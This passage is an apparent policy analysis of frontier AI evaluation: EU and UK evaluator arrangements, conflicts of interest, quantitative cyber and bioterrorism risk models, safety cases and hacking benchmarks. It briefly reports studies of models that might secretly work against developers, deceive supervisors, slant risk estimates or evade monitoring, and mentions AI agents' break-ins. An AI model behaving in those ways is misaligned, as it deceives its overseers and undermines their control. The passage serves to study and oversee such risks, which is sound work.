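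The AI Office has started work on something like accreditation for external evaluators. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October, says evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence and asked for clarifications. The office describes its position as provisional.

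The office faces a trade-off in setting the standard for evaluators. If the standard is high, fewer evaluators will qualify, and more companies will be able to claim that they could not find one. A low standard would let companies satisfy the Code with a weak or friendly evaluator. The office could make the exception harder to abuse by publishing a list of qualified evaluators, since a company would then have to explain why none of them was suitable.

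Companies tend to see external testing as a supplement to their own. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. "Where appropriate", outsiders can confirm the results, apply independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. The Code is stricter because it makes outside evaluation the norm and requires the company to justify an exception.

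### Embedded evaluation

An outside evaluator usually gets a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator sees the company as an employee would, over an extended period. They should be able to study things that no test through an interface can show, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors, or what the company's agents have done on the company's machines.

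In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such arrangements would need to be credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

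The letter sets five conditions. Companies may not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators should come from several organisations with different expertise, and these should be able to say where they disagree. Evaluators should be free to speak directly to the company's board and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions should be allowed only on narrow grounds and for a limited time. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

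OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
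- Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo's terms are the clearest. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. According to thezvi's blog post on the agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed but can't remove a finding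 because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out how far this is from employee-like access. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview, and it can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

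The blog post welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators are good, but says they fall short of Altman's promise. That judgement seems fair. OpenAI has met the letter's condition about admitting several organisations, but not the one about access, since it offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use and decides whom Apollo may talk to. Apollo's right to describe what it could not examine is still valuable, because readers of its reports will be able to see what the evidence doesn't cover.

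Time may matter as much as access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had six days on site, over three visits. There was so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Four months should let Apollo's team read more of the evidence themselves.

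The AI Office is considering what part embedded evaluation should play under the AI Act. It has scheduled an online workshop for January 2027 and will choose participants from those who submit proposals. The European Commission refers applicants to a white paper by the research institute GovAI, Apollo's published principles and the Forum's letter. Its questions include who should grade embedded evaluators, whether they should see logs of how a company uses its models internally, how long a company may delay publication, and how a report should show what has been cut. It also raises cooling-off periods between jobs and the rotation of individual evaluators.

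### Working for both sides

METR helps the Commission judge the risk that companies lose control of their models, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. While the Commission was questioning OpenAI about its agents' break-ins, METR signed an agreement to begin new assessments at the company. There is no sign that METR has acted improperly, but a regulator would normally worry about an adviser in this position.

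In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies several conflicts of interest that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would miss. Its checklist covers evaluator staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left such a job or are about to take one. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

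Bak-Coleman describes two real cases involving METR. One person on a METR assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet the answer to the checklist's question about employment was "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job.

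Ties to a developer's competitors can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. The rules for panels that write American heart-disease guidelines are stricter. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

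| Who | Ties to AI companies that the rules cover |
|---|---|
| Members of the scientific panel | Any job or contract during the two-year term that could affect independence |
| Experts appointed for an Article 92 evaluation | Contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and shared ownership, management, staff or resources |
| Evaluators who follow AEF-1 | Control by the company under evaluation; disclosure of staff who work for it or a direct competitor at the time |

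An evaluator that depends on access to frontier models and hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it, even if no money changes hands. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the two. Declaring interests cannot remove this problem. Legal access can reduce it, since an expert appointed under Article 92 gets access to the model on the Commission's authority. But an expert who also wants to work with OpenAI next year is still under some of the same pressure.

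There are also serious arguments for hiring evaluators who have worked with the companies. Someone who has spent months with a company's agents knows how to get the best performance out of them, which records the company keeps, and how to recognise an evasive answer. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with such experience would have to rely on people who know frontier models mainly from the public versions, and the companies could easily outmanoeuvre them. Government contracts also give evaluators a source of work that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Rules that are normal in medicine may do more harm here, because medical journals have plenty of other experts to turn to, while a 48-month exclusion could leave the AI Office with almost nobody to test for loss of control.

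A sensible compromise would depend on the task. The conflict is least troubling when contractors build tests and risk models, since the AI Office will use these on every company and can have somebody else check them. It is worst when an expert judges a company that is also a client or a possible employer. In those cases the office could adopt the heart doctors' rule. METR, for example, could explain its evidence about OpenAI, and people without ties to OpenAI or its rivals would write the conclusion. The office would still need to keep contractors from passing its private tests to the companies they work with.

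The evaluators also help write the rules for evaluators. The 19 organisations at the AI Office's workshop had experience of the kind of work that the scoring system will cover. Senior people at FAR.AI, SaferAI, SecureBio and GovAI, all of which work on the Commission's CBRN lot, signed the letter that the Commission now offers as an example to follow. Nobody else knows the subject as well, but the office should expect their advice to be better on technical skill than on how strict to be about conflicts of interest.

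In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposed federally funded research centres as American assessors. She modelled her proposal on the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. The centres would largely avoid this conflict, because their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. But that restriction could also leave them with less experience of frontier models than METR or Apollo.

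### Staff and pay

Governments need outsiders less if they can hire good testers themselves, but the EU has found that difficult. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In 2026 it had only 145.

The AI safety unit, the office's technical core, is much smaller. Before the office gained its enforcement powers, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was lending support. The unit has to cover every systemic risk and every major developer, as well as supervise the contractors.

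Pay is an obstacle to hiring. The AI Office's advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. The British government has let UK AISI pay above normal civil service rates, which should help it keep testers on its own staff. At least one UK AISI researcher has moved to the AI Office. Hiring in Brussels also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

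AI Office staff have to be EU citizens, and officials also feel pressure to balance nationalities. The tender lets the Commission buy help from METR and EquiStamp, which are American, even though it couldn't hire most of their employees.

Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a technical risk. SecureBio won a contract for biological tests from the American centre now called CAISI before it won its share of the EU work. Sharing a supplier saves money and makes results easier to compare. But if SecureBio has overlooked a route to a biological weapon, its tests could miss that danger in both the US and the EU.

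## Risk models and how test results enter them

Before the AI Office's contractors write new tests, they have to work out with the office how an AI model could contribute to each kind of harm. A test can show that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict the model would rather know how many more companies will lose money because of it, and how much. A risk model is an attempt to use the test score to estimate that harm.

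*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's task to a ladder. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI can supply others, and any rungs still missing keep the attacker from doing harm. A good test would measure the rungs that AI adds for a particular kind of attacker, since a model that explains what a criminal already knows adds very little.

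Engineers have built risk models for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear power station by breaking the catastrophe into smaller failures, giving each a probability, and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI model because people can use it for almost anything.

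### From a scenario to a number

The modeller starts with a scenario, because "AI-enabled hacking" is too vague to estimate. The most detailed published example comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of the lead authors work at SaferAI, which is also one of the AI Office's contractors on weapons risks. They define a scenario by its attacker, its target and the method of attack. In one of their scenarios, mid-level hackers exploit a flaw in software that a small firm exposes to the internet, steal the firm's files, lock the originals, and demand a ransom. (Other schemes divide things up a little differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) follows one from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which asks about the environment, the source of the threat and the capability.)

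Modellers then list the steps that the attacker has to complete. For hacking, they can take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so modellers in those fields must write their own.

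The modeller then estimates each step twice, for attackers without AI and for attackers with it. The basic formula is:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

If an attack has three steps, and the attacker must complete all of them, then:

> probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Sometimes an attacker has two ways to complete a step and can try both. If they work 30% and 40% of the time and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 58%.

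### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals try to extort money from small firms. They have to get into a firm's network, reach the machines that hold its important files, and lock the files before anyone stops them.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Can a test of the AI model inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 150 | No |
| Getting in | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
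| Reaching the files, having got in | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Locking the files, having reached them | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| *Probability of success* | *0.06* | *0.12* | |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | Only slightly |
| *Expected harm per year* | *$12 million* | *$36 million* | |

Expected harm triples because there are half as many attempts again and each one is twice as likely to succeed.

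Testers could learn something about the three steps by having an AI agent attack a simulated network, or by giving human volunteers access to the model. They would still have to interpret the results to some extent, since a real firm may have better defences than the simulation. But they can't find out how many criminals will use the model by testing it. That depends on what else the criminals could do for money, how likely the police are to catch them, and whether they have heard that the model works. Analysts have to estimate the number from crime records, intelligence and judgement.

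The estimate of expected harm depends heavily on the number of attempts. With AI, expected harm would be $24 million if attempts stayed at 100 and $72 million if they rose to 300, compared with $12 million without AI. A laboratory could get the same test scores in both cases, and so could not use them to tell which case applied.

Conditional probabilities are also easy to get wrong. Suppose the 0.6 for reaching the files was an average for all attackers, including those too unskilled to get into the network. Those who get in are probably more skilled than average, and perhaps 80% of them would reach the files. The probability of success would then be 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16, and expected harm would be $48 million instead of $36 million.

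Multiplying the inputs also compounds their errors. If the true values of all five inputs in the "with AI" column were a quarter higher than estimated, expected harm would be about $110 million, three times the original figure. Modellers therefore usually give each input a range. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible harms, some more likely than others.

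### Getting the numbers from experts

Modellers ask experts to estimate probabilities that police records don't contain, such as the chance that a mid-level hacker with a good AI model breaks into a small firm's systems. Most modellers use a version of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. Experts estimate separately, receive anonymous feedback on what the others thought, and then estimate again.

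SaferAI used a variant in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the hacking study, explains that asking these four questions reduces overconfidence. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons at an online workshop chaired by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They then gave their final estimates.

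SaferAI phrased its questions to experts so that test results could be used in the risk model. It took hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two public benchmarks and asked how likely the attacker would be to complete each step if an AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The answers form a table that links each task to the experts' estimates for every step. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst finds the hardest task it can solve and reads off the estimates. Analysts can also get estimates for models that don't exist yet by looking up tasks that no current model can solve.

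This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario had ten inputs and five levels of difficulty for each, so every expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, with reasons. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to probabilities being capped at 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

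Experts who disagree with their colleagues should probably be less sure of their own view and give wider ranges. Among the nine experts, the correlation between distance from the group and width of ranges was modest, averaging 0.38, and for one expert it was just 0.08.

To save time, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts and provide the estimates for the other eight scenarios. One human expert then checked the results for implausible figures. Both the model and the human experts estimated the ransomware scenario, and there the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' figure for the rise in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models to make such estimates, cites an earlier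 study in which a model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

Jackson and colleagues also worry that using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is circular. The estimating model may share the blind spots of the models it assesses, and a more capable one might slant its answers if it can infer how they will be used. The researchers would still allow such estimates, with human oversight, because human experts are scarce.

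### Bayesian networks

SaferAI combines the experts' estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect boxes and the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that feed into it. The benchmark score is at the top. The chance of completing each step depends on that score and on the step before, and total harm depends on everything above it. If the score changes, a computer can recalculate the rest. Each round of the simulation uses one expert's estimates throughout, so that an expert who is pessimistic about every step also produces a pessimistic total.

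Modellers who use a network must also decide what depends on what. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Allowing for every possible connection quickly becomes impractical, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them.

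In an earlier paper, Jackson and a partly different group of co-authors proposed a network that covers a whole type of threat rather than the steps of a particular attack. It includes defences and estimates the probability that the risk exceeds a preset limit. Neither kind of network handles how attackers and defenders react to each other, because a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. For example, a firm may fix its software the day after an attack, which makes the estimate of an attacker's chance of getting in out of date.

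### What SaferAI's models show

SaferAI built nine risk models for attacks ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, giving attackers the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks would raise it further. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it improved their chances of success or made each successful attack more damaging.

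The "seven out of nine" result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team had dropped scenarios in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference, so most of the remaining ones would be expected to show an effect. And human experts estimated AI's effects in only one of the nine scenarios.

The largest increase with the AI of that time was in email fraud by amateurs. But neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. Claude reasoned that AI helps with writing personalised emails, which may well be right but had little to do with the benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable test.

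In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The rationale Claude generated was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction shown in the bar chart came from the shape of Claude's estimates. The figures for attackers without AI included a small chance of very large losses, while Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowers the average.

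The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, and that seems right. The conversion table may also be out of date. In October 2025 the best models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. By April 2026 Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably closer to the current situation, but the human experts were least certain about those estimates.

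### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, models only the risk that an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

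Righetti then asks what would happen if an AI model crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomised trial, access to the model lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus. The second is that the model helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

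| Estimate (90% range in brackets) | Without such AI | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

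If AI also helped people discover dangerous new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. None of these figures accounts for safeguards or other new precautions.

Much of the increase comes from the large number of science and engineering graduates. The risk model assumes that there are about 20 million of them and that 1% could already make a virus. It also assumes that 20% of the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could do so. Raising the graduates' share from 1% to 11% adds two million capable people, while doubling the biologists' share adds only 30,000. An AI model that doesn't help experts could therefore be more dangerous than one that helps only experts, which is a good reason to run trials with beginners.

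Righetti also assumes that people outside specialist biology would be twice as likely to *try* if such an AI existed. No trial of the AI could confirm this, because it is a judgement about potential terrorists, and they are so rare that there is very little data to base it on.

The agreement between Righetti and the reviewers is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers gave their estimates while reviewing his report, so they may have stayed close to his figures. The ranges are also very wide. With AI, the top of Righetti's range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom. Experts who applied similar models to nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions.

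Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said it is difficult to measure how much AI adds because biological data are uncertain, places differ, and practical skills that nobody writes down are important.

### Thresholds

A risk model can help a government choose the test result at which a company must act. The government decides how much harm it will tolerate and works backwards to a test score. Suppose it sets a limit of $30 million a year in the invented ransomware example. With 150 attempts a year and $2 million lost each time one succeeds, each attempt's probability of success must be at most 0.10. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 0.4 and leaves the chance of locking the files at 0.5, the chance of reaching the files must be at most 0.5. Experts would say which test score corresponds to a 0.5 chance of reaching the files, and that score would become the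 threshold.

With 300 attempts, staying within the same limit would require the chance of reaching the files to be at most 0.25, but attackers already have a 0.4 chance without AI. The threshold for the AI model therefore depends heavily on the number of attackers, which testing can't measure. At some plausible values of that number, no threshold for this step would keep the harm within the limit.

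Righetti's thresholds are an example. He values a death at a little over $8 million, so the extra 12,000 deaths a year come to about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's framework counts harm as "severe". The reviewers' estimates give only about 6,000 extra deaths, or roughly $50 billion, which is half that level. Two groups that roughly agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether the same trial result had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

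Most companies set thresholds by what a model can do, while laws more often refer to harm. California's law, for instance, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests why companies and researchers rely so much on trials with people when they examine chemical and biological weapons: nobody has reliable estimates for events so rare and severe.

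Tests can be connected to harms without calculation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biological tests into public ones, private ones on knowledge with both good and bad uses, and private ones on work that leads directly to dangerous agents. Meta chose them to help assess two catastrophic outcomes in its safety framework. The tests cover knowledge and experimental design, and Meta acknowledges that other abilities could matter. This is a reasonable way to decide what to test, but a company that uses it still has to judge what score would justify holding the model back.

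### What the EU requires and the UK has commissioned

The EU's Code of Practice includes most of the steps above. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, collect information that doesn't come from the model (such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts), test the model, and build a risk model from the results. They must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

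Signatories must also sort each main risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't release the model until it has made changes and repeated the process.

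However, companies set their own tiers and don't have to use numbers. Under the Code, a single word such as "moderate" can serve as an estimate of risk. The Code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art" without defining the term. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with Oxford researchers, notes that the Code also doesn't say who should decide what qualifies or how to settle competing claims. The memo argues that a process involving the wider community of experts should determine the state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus that a regulator could simply adopt.

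At present, a regulator who reads in a company's report that a risk is "moderate" has little to compare that estimate with. The AI Office may get a more definite standard from its contractors' workshops, which are to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. It could then compare a company's estimate with its own.

On 2 October 2025 DSIT, the ministry that UK AISI belongs to, awarded SaferAI a contract worth £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). The ministry gave "technical reasons" for not holding a competition. It doesn't appear to have published the review, so outsiders can't tell what SaferAI recommended or whether the institute followed the advice.

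SaferAI therefore advises both UK AISI and the AI Office on how to assess risk. Several of its staff also co-wrote Jackson and colleagues' survey of the field, which openly describes the weaknesses of SaferAI's approach. But if the UK and the EU end up with similar methods, this shouldn't count as two independent judgements that the methods are sound.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The main objection to this kind of modelling is that multiplying guesses produces a figure, such as "$36 million a year", that looks like a precise measurement. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that adding detail to a model can create "a false sense of accuracy" when there is little data behind it.

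Nobody can check the totals from AI risk models. An insurer can compare its flood model with a century of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Records are poor even for ordinary hacking, because attackers don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and databases of software flaws rarely note whether anyone used AI to exploit them. As more attackers use AI, it is also getting harder to know what they would achieve without it, and those estimates may soon have to come entirely from experiments.

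Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks the 0.6 in the worked example is too high can explain why, which is much harder with a phrase like "elevated risk". Experiments can also test some of the guesses, and readers can see how the results change the estimate. If a trial showed that attackers with AI reached the files 45% of the time instead of 60%, expected harm would fall from $36 million to $27 million.

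This reply is convincing for the steps of an attack, where trials and simulations provide some evidence. It is much less convincing for the number of attackers. A government will learn that it underestimated that number only when attacks increase and the harm has begun, which would be far too late for epidemics.

False precision does less harm when people use a risk model to compare defences than when they use it to declare an AI model safe. In the worked example, a defence that halves the chance of getting in halves the expected harm, while one that deters a fifth of attackers reduces it by a fifth. That comparison holds even if the $2 million figure is badly wrong, so a poor risk model can still help people choose between defences. Declaring an AI model safe requires the total expected harm, which is the least reliable part of the estimate. The total is also likely to be too low, because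 modellers can cover only some of the scenarios, and the ones they leave out count as zero.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do, and checking whether a conclusion holds when the inputs change. Most of the workshop participants wanted modellers to revise their work not only on fixed dates but also when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. It would also help to report each estimate with its range. The abstract of Righetti's report puts the increase at 12,000 deaths a year and says that the forecasts are very uncertain, but the ranges appear only later in the report, and a minister's briefing might leave them out.

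Secrecy weakens the case for using numbers. Some workshop participants wanted to publish the structure of a risk model but give the detailed figures only to trusted bodies, since a list of an attack's weakest points could help an attacker. That is surely right for biological weapons. But then only a few people can correct the guesses behind the figures, and if those people all come from the same small group of organisations, errors may go uncorrected for a long time.

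### Safety cases

A company can also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, takes its definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence and describes several attempts to apply the idea to AI. UK AISI has also been researching safety cases, including what evidence they should include about a company's organisation and how people will use a model.

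A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not lead to a serious increase in cyberattacks", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues published a template for an "inability" argument, in which a company claims that its model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. For each combination of attacker, method and target, the company shows that the model fails at tasks the attack would require it to do.

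For the most capable models, that argument no longer works for hacking. OpenAI has put Astra in its own "Critical" category, so it can't claim that the model lacks the ability. It has to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model and that monitoring will catch the model if it misbehaves. Both arguments are harder to support because they depend on how well defences will work against people or a model trying to get past them.

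A regulator may find a safety case easier to question than a risk model. The AI Office could pick the weakest claim in the case and ask what the company would do if it turned out to be false. The Code already requires companies to explain to the office in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

But a safety case doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and it is only as complete as the list of dangers it is based on. It also starts from the conclusion the company wants to reach, so evidence against that conclusion is easy to overlook. Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary. The risk model would estimate how likely each route to harm is, and the safety case would explain why those estimates justify a release.

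Neither method can make up for a missing test. UK AISI had not finished its work on Astra by the release, so a safety case that relied on OpenAI's monitoring would have had to use the company's own evidence.

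## Automated tests of capability

SaferAI's risk models for hacking start from a benchmark score, which depends partly on the testers' decisions. Testers choose the tasks, set a computing budget, and decide how many times to repeat each task and how to handle a model that cheats. UK AISI has described most of these decisions for its hacking tests, so those tests are a good example to trace from design to report.

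### Designing the tasks

The simplest test is a list of questions with known answers. In 2024, UK AISI gave five models more than 600 private, expert-written questions on biology and chemistry. It gave the same questions to human experts, who could search the web and had up to an hour. Three of the models did about as well as the experts, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

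A question set is quick to run, but it mostly tests knowledge. Hacking also involves trying things, reading the error messages and trying again, so testers let the model work as an agent with software tools. UK AISI's short hacking tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a small simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The full suite has 96 tasks, 70 of which the institute uses for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the 70 by difficulty: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners, and 8 for experts with over ten years' experience. Scores at the expert level therefore depend on very few puzzles.

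Each puzzle tests only one or two skills, while a cyber range tests whether a model can combine skills over a long attack. One of UK AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", is the company network that Mythos Preview attacked. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full attack takes 32 steps. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

The institute also records how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the short tasks and had experts estimate the rest. It can use these times to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks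 in the suite.

Time horizons are easy to explain to a minister, but the evidence for the longest tasks is weak. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. Other experts might have been faster or slower. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

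### Running and scoring the test

To run a model as an agent, testers connect it to a program that carries out its commands and shows it the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version built on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. The model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Once the record of its work reaches 130,000 tokens, the model summarises the earlier part and continues from the summary, because it could not process the full record of a long attack at once.

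Tests should also match the conditions a capable attacker would have. In a 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Only testers the developers trust can get a closed model without those filters.

UK AISI uses the same fairly simple program to test every model. Developers or attackers who tailored the tools to a particular model could probably get it to perform better, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. But using the same program makes comparisons fairer, because the testers don't put much more work into one model than another.

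Scoring is easy when the model has to find a flag, and on a range testers can count the steps it completes. Written answers need a judge, and UK AISI often uses another language model as the judge. The institute has also published a statistical method for checking how reliable such judges are.

Testers also have to decide how to score several attempts at the same task. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves every task in exactly one of five attempts has a pass@5 of 100% and an average success rate of 20%. Pass@5 is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the average success rate is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

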